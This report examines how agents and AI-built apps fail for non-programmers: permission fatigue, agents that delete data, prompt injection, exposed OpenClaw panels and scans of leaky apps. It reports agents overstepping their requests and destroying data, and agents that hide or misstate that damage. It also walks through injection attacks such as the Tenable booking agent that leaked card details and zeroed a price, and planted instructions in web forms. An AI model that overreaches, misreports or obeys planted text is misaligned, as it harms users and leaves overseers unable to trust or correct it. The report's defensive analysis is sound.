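Many coding agents ask the user before acting, which seems the obvious remedy. The usual objection is that people stop reading the requests. Anthropic initially reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the figure had risen to 97% by August 2026, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most requests are for harmless commands, which users should approve.

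Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and partway through each session it replaced one approval request with a plainly dangerous command. The command was refused by 143 testers (13.6%). The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less reason to care because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. But indifference alone is unlikely to explain the decline over a session, and there is little reason to expect non-programmers who cannot read the command to do better than professional testers.

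People without software backgrounds did better in a different setting. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of everyday tasks such as email and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions exceeded the user's request. One group approved each action, one relied on an automated reviewer, and one set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Yan's counts imply that about 60% of the excessive actions went ahead in the group that set rules, and about 40% in the group that approved each action. The automated reviewer did slightly worse than the people approving each action.

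The rules failed because participants usually chose to be asked and then approved most of the agent's requests. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. A platform that lets makers write their own safety rules may have the same problem.

Yan's participants probably blocked more than Anthropic's testers did because they saw few requests, many of them objectionable, about matters they understood. Anthropic's usage data also suggest that the subject of a request matters. Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its requests to run single commands, though they may reject a plan simply because they want a different feature. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that once reviewers tire, asking them about more actions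 can let more harmful ones through. This conclusion comes from modelling and was not tested on people.

So an agent should rarely ask for approval, and when it does, it should state what the action will do, as in "this will delete all 1,206 customer records". This doesn't help if the agent is wrong about the effect. The PocketOS agent wrote afterwards that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. If so, a request written by the agent would have falsely reassured Crane. The warning has to come from the database or the host, which can check what the command will delete.

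Anthropic's alternative is a second model that reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous or unauthorised. It blocked 89% of the commands in the experiment with the testers. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, it missed 17%, mostly because it interpreted the user's words as broader permission than the user intended. It is still a large improvement on Turbo mode or its equivalents, but it is less reliable than withholding permission to delete, because the second model can misjudge an action. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems, but this doesn't help a maker who has nobody to ask.

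### Backups the agent cannot reach

All three owners got most or all of their data back, and in each case a copy had survived somewhere the agent had not touched. But in 40% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether recovery was possible, nobody could fully repair the damage. The true share is probably lower, because people are more likely to post about a disaster than about a file they restored in a minute.

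A backup has to be stored where the agent's credentials do not work. Crane thought he had backups, but the command that deleted the database also deleted them. Delayed deletion gives similar protection. Railway already kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours, but it carried out deletion requests from software immediately. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. An employee replied that deletions requested by software were immediate and permanent. Railway extended the delay to these requests only after Crane's post had spread.

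Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that provides a more general form of undo by holding back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. They gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agent noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes seemed to the agent to be part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions. YoloFS protects files on a computer, so it would have suited Tassos's case, but it would not have stopped a request to Railway.

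Undoing a deletion also depends on somebody noticing it, and the agent may not report it. In 68% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in another 11% it made false statements about the damage. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claims about his database. To do that in time, a maker has to check the records directly before the undo period ends. If an agent deleted the salon's bookings at closing time on Saturday and nobody looked until Tuesday morning, a 48-hour delay would have expired.

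## Demonstrations of prompt injection against agents built without code

An agent can also do damage because a stranger has told it to. If the salon's booking app passes customers' messages to a model, prompt injection is possible even if an expert has checked every line of the app and found the database rules sound, because the weakness is in how models read text.

Databases once had a similar problem. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and carelessly written programs ran them. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the customer's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. Nobody has found an equally reliable way to separate instructions from other text in language models. Developers train models to give the owner's instructions priority, but the right wording can sometimes get around this training. Willison (2025) quotes the security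 expert Bruce Schneier, who wrote in August 2025 that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks".

In direct injection, the attacker chats with the agent, reads its answers and tries again. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves text where the agent will read it later, such as an email, a form or a web page. Indirect attackers don't need to choose a victim because, as Anthropic points out, one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that follows its instructions. With either kind of attack, the harm depends on the agent's permissions.

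### A free holiday

The security company Tenable built a travel-booking agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio to see what a stranger could get out of it. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), Tenable's report, describes an agent that could create bookings, look them up by number and edit them without human approval. It also had a price list for extras such as spa days. The bookings were stored in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared files and lists, and contained invented names and card numbers. According to SecurityBrief UK, Tenable had told the agent to verify a customer's identity before sharing or changing anything.

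The agent at first refused to reveal which tools it had, then listed them when the researchers rephrased the request. It then disclosed other customers' bookings, including their card details. It also cut the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0.

Only part of this demonstration required tricking the agent. Tenable had chosen a tool that fetched a single booking, expecting that each customer would see only one. But the agent could use the tool several times in a row, and the tool did not check whose booking it was fetching. Tenable says an ordinary request was enough to get the card details. In a conventional app this would be a plain authorisation failure, much like letting any logged-in user read every record. The price change had a similar cause, since the permission to edit a booking covered every field in it.

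A model more resistant to injection might have helped less than expected, because a request for a booking by number doesn't look like an attack. The identity check existed only as a sentence in the agent's instructions. If the tool itself had returned only the logged-in customer's bookings, no prompt could have extracted anyone else's card number.

Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* notes that the weakness was not in the platform's own code. Tenable recommends splitting up data stores and restricting edits to particular fields, but its advice is addressed to companies' security teams. The salon owner has no such team and may not know that an agent's access to a price field can be restricted.

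Tenable designed the agent, supplied the data and sells a product for securing AI tools, so its test cannot show how many real agents have this flaw. The mistake is still realistic, because the tool's name suggested that it would return one item, and even security researchers had expected that to limit what a customer could see.

### Instructions left in forms and emails

In mid-2025 another security company, Zenity, tested indirect injection on its own copy of a customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. Microsoft had used McKinsey's agent to showcase the product. An email to the copy was enough to make it reply with customer data from Salesforce, which businesses use to keep track of customers. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) treats security researchers' reports with suspicion because so many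 exaggerate, but calls this one sobering. Microsoft patched the problem, according to *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025).

In September 2025 Noma Security disclosed that strangers could plant instructions for agents built with Agentforce, Salesforce's agent builder, in the public web form that businesses use to collect sales enquiries. When an agent later processed the enquiry, it could follow those instructions and send customer data out. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Salesforce responded by restricting its agents to a list of trusted web addresses and regaining control of an expired domain that attackers could have used. According to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, the company had done both by 8 September, more than two weeks before the disclosure.

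With this fix, Salesforce would refuse to send the data to an address outside the list, even if the model followed the planted instruction. But the list covered only web addresses. In April 2026, Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) described a second attack on Agentforce, again through a public enquiry form, in which the agent sent the customer records by email.

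Capsule Security, which found that flaw, also found one in Copilot Studio. Text in a SharePoint form could make a connected agent email customer data to an attacker. A safety check raised a warning during the test but did not stop the agent from sending the data, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). A warning is of little use to a salon owner who is working when it appears and doesn't see it until that evening.

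Microsoft patched its flaw in January 2026, about seven weeks after Capsule reported it. Claw Times (2026) reports that Salesforce fixed the specific scenario and made human confirmation the default before an agent sends email. Its claim that Microsoft's patch did not fully work is doubtful. As at Base44, the companies could protect many customers at once. But each fix closed only one route of attack, and the models still tended to follow planted text.

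### Personal assistants: OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the assistant behind Moltbook, is free, open-source software that lets people set up their own agent on their computer or a rented server. It was formerly called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. *ClawdPwned*, a 2026 study of its add-ons, lists workplace chats, personal data, financial accounts and social media among the things people connect to it. An assistant with that much access regularly reads text from outsiders, because anyone can email its owner.

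Attackers can also control an agent without prompt injection. Many installations have had a control panel that anyone on the internet could reach, and an attacker who gets past its login can give the agent orders directly. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the attacker then gains access to everything the agent can use, including keys, browser sessions and messaging accounts.

Several companies scanned the internet for these panels in early 2026:

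- Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) counted 21,639 on 31 January.
- Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reports more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February.
- SecurityScorecard found 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*.
- By March an analysis of Censys data had identified 63,070 live installations, according to CyberDesserts' *OpenClaw Security Risks* (2026), which also mentions an earlier figure of 135,000.

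The companies searched in different ways, so these numbers do not reliably show growth over time. They also count every panel that strangers could reach, whether or not strangers could use it. Most of the installations in the Censys scan still required an access token, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* (2026). SecurityScorecard classed 63% of the installations it observed as vulnerable. Techzine (2026) reports that the developers released a version on 29 January that fixed the known flaws, but that most installations were running older versions.

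The sources disagree about OpenClaw's default setting, which affects whether the software or its users are to blame for the exposure. Techzine, following SecurityScorecard, says OpenClaw accepted connections from the whole internet by default, which would have exposed users who changed nothing. Censys says the default was to accept connections only from the user's own computer, in which case exposed users had changed a setting or installed the software in an unusual way. Scans also don't show whether an owner could program. SiliconANGLE reports that the installations were concentrated at cloud and hosting companies, which suggests that many owners could at least rent a server, though some may have followed a guide without understanding it.

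OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, carry a separate risk. SC Media reports that Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills then on the official marketplace, ClawHub, and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. One campaign accounted for 335 of them. Many such skills posed as cryptocurrency or social media tools, with convincing documentation that led users to install password-stealing software, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026). These attacks targeted the person following the set-up guide, and someone who cannot read a command is unlikely to be able to tell a harmful installation step from a normal one.

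The problem continued after the first wave of publicity. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an account that on 17 May published two malicious skills for users of the financial charting site TradingView. Penligent, a security vendor, quotes Microsoft's advice that OpenClaw is "not appropriate" for an ordinary personal or work computer, which is presumably where most non-programmers would want to run it.

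### Confirmed abuse

The malicious skills are real abuse, because someone published working malware for the public to install. However, the published figures count only the skills and do not show how many people lost passwords or money.

Ordinary businesses have also used prompt injection. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts that 31 companies in 14 industries had planted to bias AI assistants' recommendations. If a salon owner asks an assistant to compare payment services, a planted instruction could bias the answer without leaving any sign. Microsoft's count doesn't measure how often these prompts work, and Microsoft says it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviours.

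The Copilot Studio and Agentforce disclosures show that an attack can work against a particular design, but none reports that a criminal used one to steal customers' data. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) says Microsoft listed the Copilot Studio flaw that Capsule found as "not exploited". SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the exposed OpenClaw installations to earlier breach activity, which Infosecurity Magazine treats as a sign that attacks were under way. This link is a correlation, and the servers could have been breached for some other reason, perhaps before their owners installed OpenClaw.

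The absence of confirmed thefts is only weak reassurance, because a hijacked agent uses its own legitimate login. If an agent that normally sends emails is tricked into emailing a customer list to an attacker, the records may show what looks like a routine email. SiliconANGLE makes a similar point about OpenClaw.

### Better models and filters

The easiest defence for a maker to add is an instruction telling the agent not to obey strangers. Tenable's agent had such instructions and did not follow them. They may deter casual misuse, but they should not be the only protection for card numbers.

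Training models to resist injection has achieved much more. Anthropic published test results in its September 2026 system card (the safety report released with a model) for Claude Fable 5.1. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, ran the test using 1,804 indirect attacks from its public competitions, covering 37 scenarios. A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. The 15-attempt rate was 9.2% for the best model from another company and between 24% and 53% for most.

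OpenAI's figures come from a different test, so they aren't directly comparable. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of indirect ones. The figure for indirect attacks matters more for an agent that reads email.

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success about as much as simple probability would suggest. In the Gray Swan test, 0.4% of single attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded, and the measured chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 4.8%. If attempts were independent, that chance would be 1 − 0.996¹⁵, or about 5.8%. A low success rate per attempt is therefore less reassuring when anyone can message the agent repeatedly.

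Anthropic warns that testing against fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security. It also reports harder tests, in which attackers adapted to the scenarios or reused attacks that had worked on an older Claude model. The filters in these tests check what the agent reads before the model acts on it.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts that succeeded without filters | Attempts that succeeded with filters | Scenarios broken with filters |
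|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Using a browser (filters plus a check on actions) | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

Gray Swan had trained its automated attacker on the same scenarios used in the test and gave it 200 attempts at each, so the coding figures are less alarming than they look. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually know less about their target and risk detection if they keep trying. That argument is reasonable for a company that monitors its systems, but less convincing for a salon's public chat assistant, where a stranger can experiment for hours and nobody reads the logs.

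When the stronger coding test was run without filters, another safeguard judged about 64% of the requests to be potentially sensitive and passed them from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, so every success was against the older model. Even if a maker selects the best model, a weaker one may process the attacker's text.

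Resistance has improved quickly in some settings. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time, rising to 78.6% when the attacker had 200 attempts. Seven months later, only two of 2,800 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in screen-based tasks, although the tests may not have been identical. Opus 4.6 had a perfect score for resisting attacks in coding tests, but a stronger attacker later succeeded in about 91% of its coding attempts against the newer Opus 5. This suggests that a perfect score can be due as much to the attacker's weakness as to the model's resistance.

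Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents a successor to Fable 5.1. Attackers' methods have also changed. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security vendor PromptArmor, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider it tested, among them Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

### Limits on data and actions

Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. He uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination, in an agent, of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and the ability to send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents an attacker from stealing data this way, and he thinks the last is usually the easiest to remove. Salesforce's list of trusted addresses follows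 this approach, but the later email attack shows how hard it can be to find every way an agent can send information out.

The trifecta is a good test for the risk of data theft, but it does not cover everything an injected agent can do. In Tenable's demonstration, the agent's permission to edit a price was enough to get a free holiday without any secret leaving the system. The agent also gave the attacker card details in its ordinary chat replies, so blocking outgoing email would not have helped. A public agent needs limits on which records it can fetch and which fields it can change, even if it can communicate only with the customer using it.

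Limits make agents less useful, since the salon's assistant cannot confirm appointments by email if it is barred from sending any. A reasonable compromise would let it trigger a fixed confirmation message to the address on the booking, with only the date and time filled in from the database. A planted instruction might still cause an unnecessary confirmation, but the model could not add the customer list to the message.

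Makers can get some of these protections without understanding them. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, always runs the input filters, and Claude Code by default combines them with a check on actions. In the browser test, that combination stopped all 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1. Salesforce's confirmation step for emails is also on by default, although people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them. Customers still have to make some fixes themselves. Hackread reports that Salesforce advised its customers to enforce trusted addresses and check their enquiries for suspicious entries.

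A maker can also choose a few useful safeguards in plain language, such as having the agent draft emails instead of sending them, leaving the main mailbox unconnected, or keeping card numbers out of any list the agent reads. Restricting an agent to one customer's records or to particular fields is usually harder, because someone has to understand how the data is organised. Unless the platform sets those restrictions itself or offers them as a simple option, the maker will probably rely on written instructions instead.

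## Scans of apps on the public internet

A scan runs the same test on thousands of apps, so unlike case reports, it can show how common a failure is. The team running the scan first collects web addresses. Its software then loads each page as a visitor's browser would and reads the code it receives. Some teams also use the public key in that code to request records from the database. Published failure rates vary from about 1% to 98%, mostly because the teams counted different things.

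### Lovable's showcase in 2025

The scan behind CVE-2025-48757 covered 1,645 apps that Lovable had featured on its own website. In 170 of them, or 10.3%, a stranger could read or change data that the database rules should have protected. These apps had 303 affected endpoints, which are addresses where an app's server or database answers requests. Semafor reported that the person who found the flaw worked at Replit, a Lovable competitor.

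The finder's account, *statement on CVE 2025 48757* (2025), gives anonymised examples. Some endpoints exposed tables of users, transactions and subscriptions, while others exposed keys or tokens for outside services such as Google Maps. The script checked only homepages and never logged in, so it would have missed flaws deeper inside an app. But apps that Lovable featured probably had more users and data than the average project, and so more to expose.

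A post on X in November 2026 said the scan had found 170 apps that left "their entire database" open. The scan does not support that claim, since 303 endpoints is fewer than two per app on average.

The security company Intruder's page *CVE-2025-48757* reproduces an entry from CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws. The entry describes weak row-level security in Lovable up to 15 April 2025 and gives it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The score measures how severe the flaw is for an affected app and doesn't account for how many apps are affected. The entry is tagged "disputed" because Lovable holds its customers responsible for that security.

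Lovable has a point about the CVE catalogue, because an entry usually describes a fault that the supplier can repair for everyone with one update, as at Base44. These faults were in the rules of many separate databases, and most of the apps in the scan did not show them. But Lovable's AI had written those rules, or left them out, for customers who often could not have checked them. Superblocks' *Lovable Vulnerability Explained* quotes a later statement in which Lovable said its AI had become much better at building secure apps but was "not yet where we want to be". This suggests that Lovable considered the problem at least partly its own.

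### Counting flaws instead of apps

Escape, a company that sells security scanners, examined more than 5,600 apps. It reported over 2,000 vulnerabilities, more than 400 exposed secrets and 175 cases of exposed personal data, including medical records and bank account numbers. According to Escape's *Methodology*, about 4,000 of the apps came from Lovable's launch directory, about 449 from the app builder Create.xyz and 159 from Base44. Escape found others through Reddit communities and Shodan, a search engine for systems connected to the internet.

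These totals count individual problems, not affected apps. One badly built app can account for a dozen flaws, so the share of the 5,600 apps with a flaw can't be calculated from the total of 2,000. The 175 cases of personal data mean that at most about 3.1% of the apps exposed such data, which would be the share if every case came from a different app.

The severity of the 2,000 flaws is also uncertain. Escape calls them "high-impact", but OffSeq's *How we found +2k vulns, 400+ secrets and 175 PII instances*, a summary on a site that tracks security threats, describes them as medium severity and counts 98 highly critical issues. Those 98 could have affected at most 1.8% of the apps.

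Escape regards its totals as minimums. Its scanner avoided anything that might disrupt an app, and the company left out websites it could identify as educational or health-related because it thought it had no right to probe them. It also admits that launch directories and community posts favour apps whose makers promote them.

The highest rate comes from Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026). Symbiotic, which also sells security products, reported at least one flaw on 1,046 of the 1,072 sites. The same number of sites lacked a "Permissions Policy" header, which tells the browser which device features, such as the camera, a page may use. So the 98% is the share of sites without that header. Symbiotic rates the omission as low severity, and many professionally built websites omit the header too.

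Symbiotic also says that 313 of the sites (29%) had a critical or high-severity flaw. On 308 of them, the scanner reported the public key in the browser code as a high-severity flaw, though Symbiotic explains in its article that this key is public by design.

The 16% of sites with a critical flaw (173 sites) deserves more attention, but this figure is also doubtful. Symbiotic says that strangers could delete records on 172 sites but read whole tables on only 39. It would be odd for so many more sites to let strangers delete records than read them. The company also says that it modified no data, so it cannot have tested this by actually deleting records. If row-level security is on and nobody has written a rule, a request to delete records removes nothing, but the database may not return an error. Symbiotic's scanner could have counted the lack of an error as a successful deletion.

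The most reliable result is that 39 sites, or 3.6% of those scanned, had readable tables. But testing for readable tables requires the database's public key, and the scanner extracted one on only 308 sites. If it could test only those sites, about 13% of the sites tested had readable tables.

Symbiotic found 58% of the sites in its sample through search engines, and some of its queries looked for configuration files that owners had published by accident, which biases the sample towards careless owners. One of its search tools also accepted any site that used Supabase, however it was built, so programmers may have built some of the "vibe coded apps".

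An article from a smaller operator shows how easily counts of apps and counts of flaws get confused. Lederer's *We scanned 1,764 vibe-coded apps. 453 had critical vulnerabilities* implies a rate of 26% in its headline, but its text describes a scan of 1,003 apps with 190 critical findings, which could have affected at most 19% of them. Even if the other 761 apps came from an earlier round, more than a third of them would have to have had a critical flaw for the total to reach 453. The article reports much lower rates for open tables, at 7% of Lovable apps and 6% of Bolt apps.

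Lederer also compares how often apps on each platform leave keys in browser code, which is more useful. The scanner, which Lederer promotes in the article, flagged keys in 17 of 251 apps hosted by Bolt (6.8%), in 18 of 67 AI-built apps at the hosting company Vercel (27%), and in no Lovable apps. Lederer says Lovable's generated code contacts outside services from the server by default, so the keys never reach the browser. The Vercel sample is small, so the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 39%. Some flagged keys may also have been harmless, since Lederer mentions live OpenAI keys in only two of the Bolt apps.

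The smallest samples can produce the highest rates. *Is Lovable Actually Secure?*, a blog post, reports that 89% of 50 Lovable projects had no row-level security. But 89% of 50 is 44.5, so the author either rounded loosely or left some projects out. The author also worked from code repositories, which may not show row-level security that someone switched on in the live database.

### Apps that open without a sign-in

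Two scans from 2026 asked whether strangers could open an app at all, and then what was in it.

Red Access, an Israeli security company, made its findings while researching employees' unauthorised use of AI tools for its customers. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* reports that the company found 380,000 publicly accessible assets built with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify (a web hosting company), and that about 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. PPC Land (2026), summarising a WIRED article from the same week, instead gives 5,000 as the number of apps with essentially no access control and reports that close to 2,000 of those seemed to expose private data. That would be about 0.5% of the 380,000.

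Red Access found the apps by searching Google and Bing for pages on the platforms' own domains, adding further search terms. Its chief executive, Dor Zvi, pointed out that this misses apps on domains their owners had bought. It also misses apps that search engines have not listed, and the results depend on the search terms chosen. The 1.3% is therefore a share of what one company's searches returned, and the share among all apps on these platforms could be much higher or lower.

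The platforms did not deny that the apps were accessible, but they disputed what this meant. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that people choose whether their apps are public, and that "public apps being accessible on the internet is expected behavior". Lovable said that creators were ultimately responsible for configuring their apps, and that the report it received contained no web addresses it could investigate. Blake Brodie, a spokesperson for Base44 and its owner Wix, also said that they had received no addresses to investigate, and that it was "trivially easy" to fabricate an app that seemed to hold real data. Brodie said that two of the supposedly exposed apps were public because their owners wanted them to be.

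Making an app public is not in itself a breach, and makers often fill unfinished apps with invented records. WIRED could not confirm that the data it saw was real or as sensitive as it looked. But invented data is unlikely to explain all of the cases. Red Access says it contacted the apparent owners of a few dozen apps, who confirmed that data had been exposed. Axios independently found several open apps, including one with a Brazilian bank's internal financial information, and some of the apps it had seen went offline after the companies learned of them. The problem is real, but the figure of 5,000 rests on Red Access's own classification.

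Brodie also called switching off Base44's access controls a deliberate act. According to Axios, however, researchers found that some of the tools made apps public by default, so users of those tools could expose an app without choosing to.

The security company Claroc examined apps made with Grok Build, which SpaceXSI (formerly xAI) launched in July 2026 to let people build and publish apps by chatting with its Grok model. Claroc tried 43,551 addresses in November and found 37,571 apps still online, of which 35,578 (94.7%) opened without a sign-in, according to *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers. Some contained confidential data* (Popular AI, 2026).

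Most of the open apps were games, calculators or landing pages, which are meant to be public. Claroc judged that about one in ten contained internal or sensitive information and that about 2% contained material of high or critical severity. It also estimated that 650 to 800 apps held private data. *Grok Build* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Claroc extrapolated this estimate from a sample. That is about 2% of the live apps, so the rate that matters to the public is about one-fiftieth of the headline rate.

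That is still a large number of apps for a product less than four months old. One app contained a list of more than 3,500 hospital employees, and another contained a briefing on an intensive care patient with laboratory results. A timesheet app sent 18 people's passwords to every visitor's browser in plain text.

Claroc found the addresses in records of the internet's naming system, which browsers use to look up sites. These records can include apps that nobody has promoted or linked to, so this sample is probably closer to ordinary use than one drawn from a showcase or a search engine. An obscure address therefore gives little protection. According to a post that Popular AI reproduces, the AI product Muse had switched off sharing in October after a researcher showed that outsiders could find some of its shared links in the same way.

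When someone publishes an app, Grok Build lets them share it with anyone who has the link, share it only with invited users, or keep it to themselves. In Claroc's paid test account, the option to share with anyone who has the link was already selected. SpaceXSI replied that apps stay private until their creators share them and that publishing takes several steps, according to *Grok Build被曝数据暴露* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Claroc's finding and SpaceXSI's reply can both be true, because a maker can click through several steps without changing the sharing option.

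SpaceXSI also said that its employees' accounts default to "only you". But employees of SpaceXSI and X had built 24 of the open apps, including one with a confidential plan for training a new salesperson. Either they had changed the setting or the default was different when they published. If the company's own employees can misjudge who will see an app, other makers can hardly be expected to do better. SpaceXSI took down the 24 apps.

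### Databases that answer strangers

An app that anyone can open can still keep its customer records private if its database rules are sound. The salon's booking page, for example, has to load without a login so that new customers can find it. Scans of databases are therefore better evidence of harm than scans of front pages, but they can also flag records that are supposed to be public.

The largest scan of Lovable apps comes from Crissy Field, a security company in Hamburg that worked with the German newspaper Handelsblatt and sells security checks. Cornelißen (2026), in *Lovable-Apps*, reports that the company found its apps in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering December 2025 to September 2026. It then narrowed them down in steps:

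| Step | Projects | Share of the previous step | Share of all projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable projects in the archive | 159,041 | | 100% |
| Using Supabase | 34,545 | 22% | 22% |
| Sending database records to a visitor without a login | 24,664 | 71% | 16% |
| Sending records that contain email addresses | 7,403 | 30% | 4.7% |

The third step includes projects that send visitors data meant to be public, such as a shop's product list or a restaurant's menu, so its total is not a count of leaks. MovilZona's *Grave problema de seguridad* (2026) nevertheless describes the 24,664 projects as having open databases, a description under which any online shop that displays its products would count as a security failure.

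The fourth step comes closer, because customers' records usually include an email address. The 7,403 projects are 30% of those that sent records without a login, 21% of those using Supabase, and 4.7% of all the Lovable projects. All three percentages are correct, but citing the first instead of the last makes the problem look six times larger. The 21% is the most relevant to the salon, because the salon needs a database.

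Crissy Field says the 30% is not a confirmed leak rate, because some of the addresses are public contact details or test data. If the salon lists each stylist with a work email, it would be among the 7,403 even with perfect rules. The company also says its sample does not represent all Lovable apps.

The count of 7,403 projects also misses some exposed apps, because it leaves out those that expose phone numbers, chats or medical notes but no email addresses. The researchers did not download whole databases, so they could have missed other open tables in a project. The records they retrieved included more than 1,000 with passport numbers and over 200,000 chat messages from a forum. These are clearly private, but nobody has published how many of the 7,403 projects had data like that.

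Handelsblatt received its first tips in August and put them to Lovable, which said the problem affected the whole industry. A second scan partly supports that reply. In September 2026 the security company UpGuard published results from about 300,000 domains that showed signs of using Supabase, whether or not an AI had built the site. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу* that strangers could read tables in 16,326 of the databases, or about 5.4% of the domains. More than half of those databases seemed to hold personal data. Abbi Labs' *security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page advertising a competing scanner, puts the number that did at 9,104, or 3.0% of the domains.

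UpGuard mostly looked at the names of tables and columns instead of reading people's records, and a column named "email" may hold only test entries. The company checked a few databases more closely and found real data, including more than 100,000 text messages at one service and 884 unencrypted passwords at another. The 5.4% figure may be too low, because UpGuard generally queried each database for one common table and could easily have missed others.

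Loupia (2026) writes in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* that the researchers blame apps designed by AI coding agents. That may be true of many of the sites, but a rate that covers all kinds of Supabase sites can't be used to confirm it.

According to Cornelißen, Christopher Helm looked at 670 German websites in May 2026 and found a much higher rate, with almost half of the Supabase databases open. That is compatible with Crissy Field's 71% if "open" includes menus and product lists, but far above anything the larger scans found if it means customer records.

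### Why the rates run from 1% to 98%

Much of the difference between the scans' results disappears when they are compared only on how many apps let strangers read private data. The table lists each scan's best-known rate next to the closest estimate of that number its figures allow.

| Scan | Best-known rate | Nearest rate for private data open to strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Lovable's showcase, 2025 | 10.3% | Up to 10.3% of apps (some exposed keys, not records) |
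| Escape | None | At most 3.1% of apps |
| Symbiotic | 98% | 3.6% of sites, or about 13% of those with a public key |
| Red Access | 1.3% | 0.5% to 1.3% of public assets |
| Claroc | 94.7% | About 2% of live apps |
| Crissy Field | 30% | 21% of projects using Supabase, including addresses meant to be public |
| UpGuard | 5.4% | 3.0% of domains using Supabase |

The rates in the last column still differ by a factor of about 40, partly because the samples contain different kinds of app. The lowest rates come from samples full of games, calculators and landing pages, many of which hold no private data. In samples made up only of sites that use Supabase, the rates run from 3% to 21%. An app that stores customers' details is therefore at considerably more risk than the average AI-built app, and the rates of 1% or 2% understate the salon owner's risk.

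Sampling accounts for some of the rest, but its effect can go in either direction. Showcases and launch directories contain apps with more features and more users, but the people who made those apps may also have taken more care because they expected visitors. Search engines favour pages that people link to, but a team can also use them to look for mistakes, as Symbiotic did. A platform could avoid these problems by drawing a random sample of apps from its own records, but nobody has published a scan of such a sample.

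Security companies ran most of these scans, and their commercial interest seems to affect their choice of headline more than the underlying counts. Symbiotic's tables contain all the data needed to get from 98% down to 3.6%, and Crissy Field warned against the interpretation of its results that news sites later published.

Secondhand accounts also apply percentages to the wrong total. The summary at the top of 凤凰网's article applies Claroc's 94.7% to all 43,551 addresses tried. About 6,000 of those addresses no longer led to a live app, so the correct share of that total is 82%.

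Another figure in circulation is that 91.5% of apps built this way have a flaw. It means little without the sample and the definition of a flaw, since counting a single missing header as a flaw can produce a rate this high, as it did in Symbiotic's 98%. It is also easy to confuse with the 91.0% that researchers obtained by auditing source code, which is a different kind of measurement.

### Flaws that a logged-out scan misses

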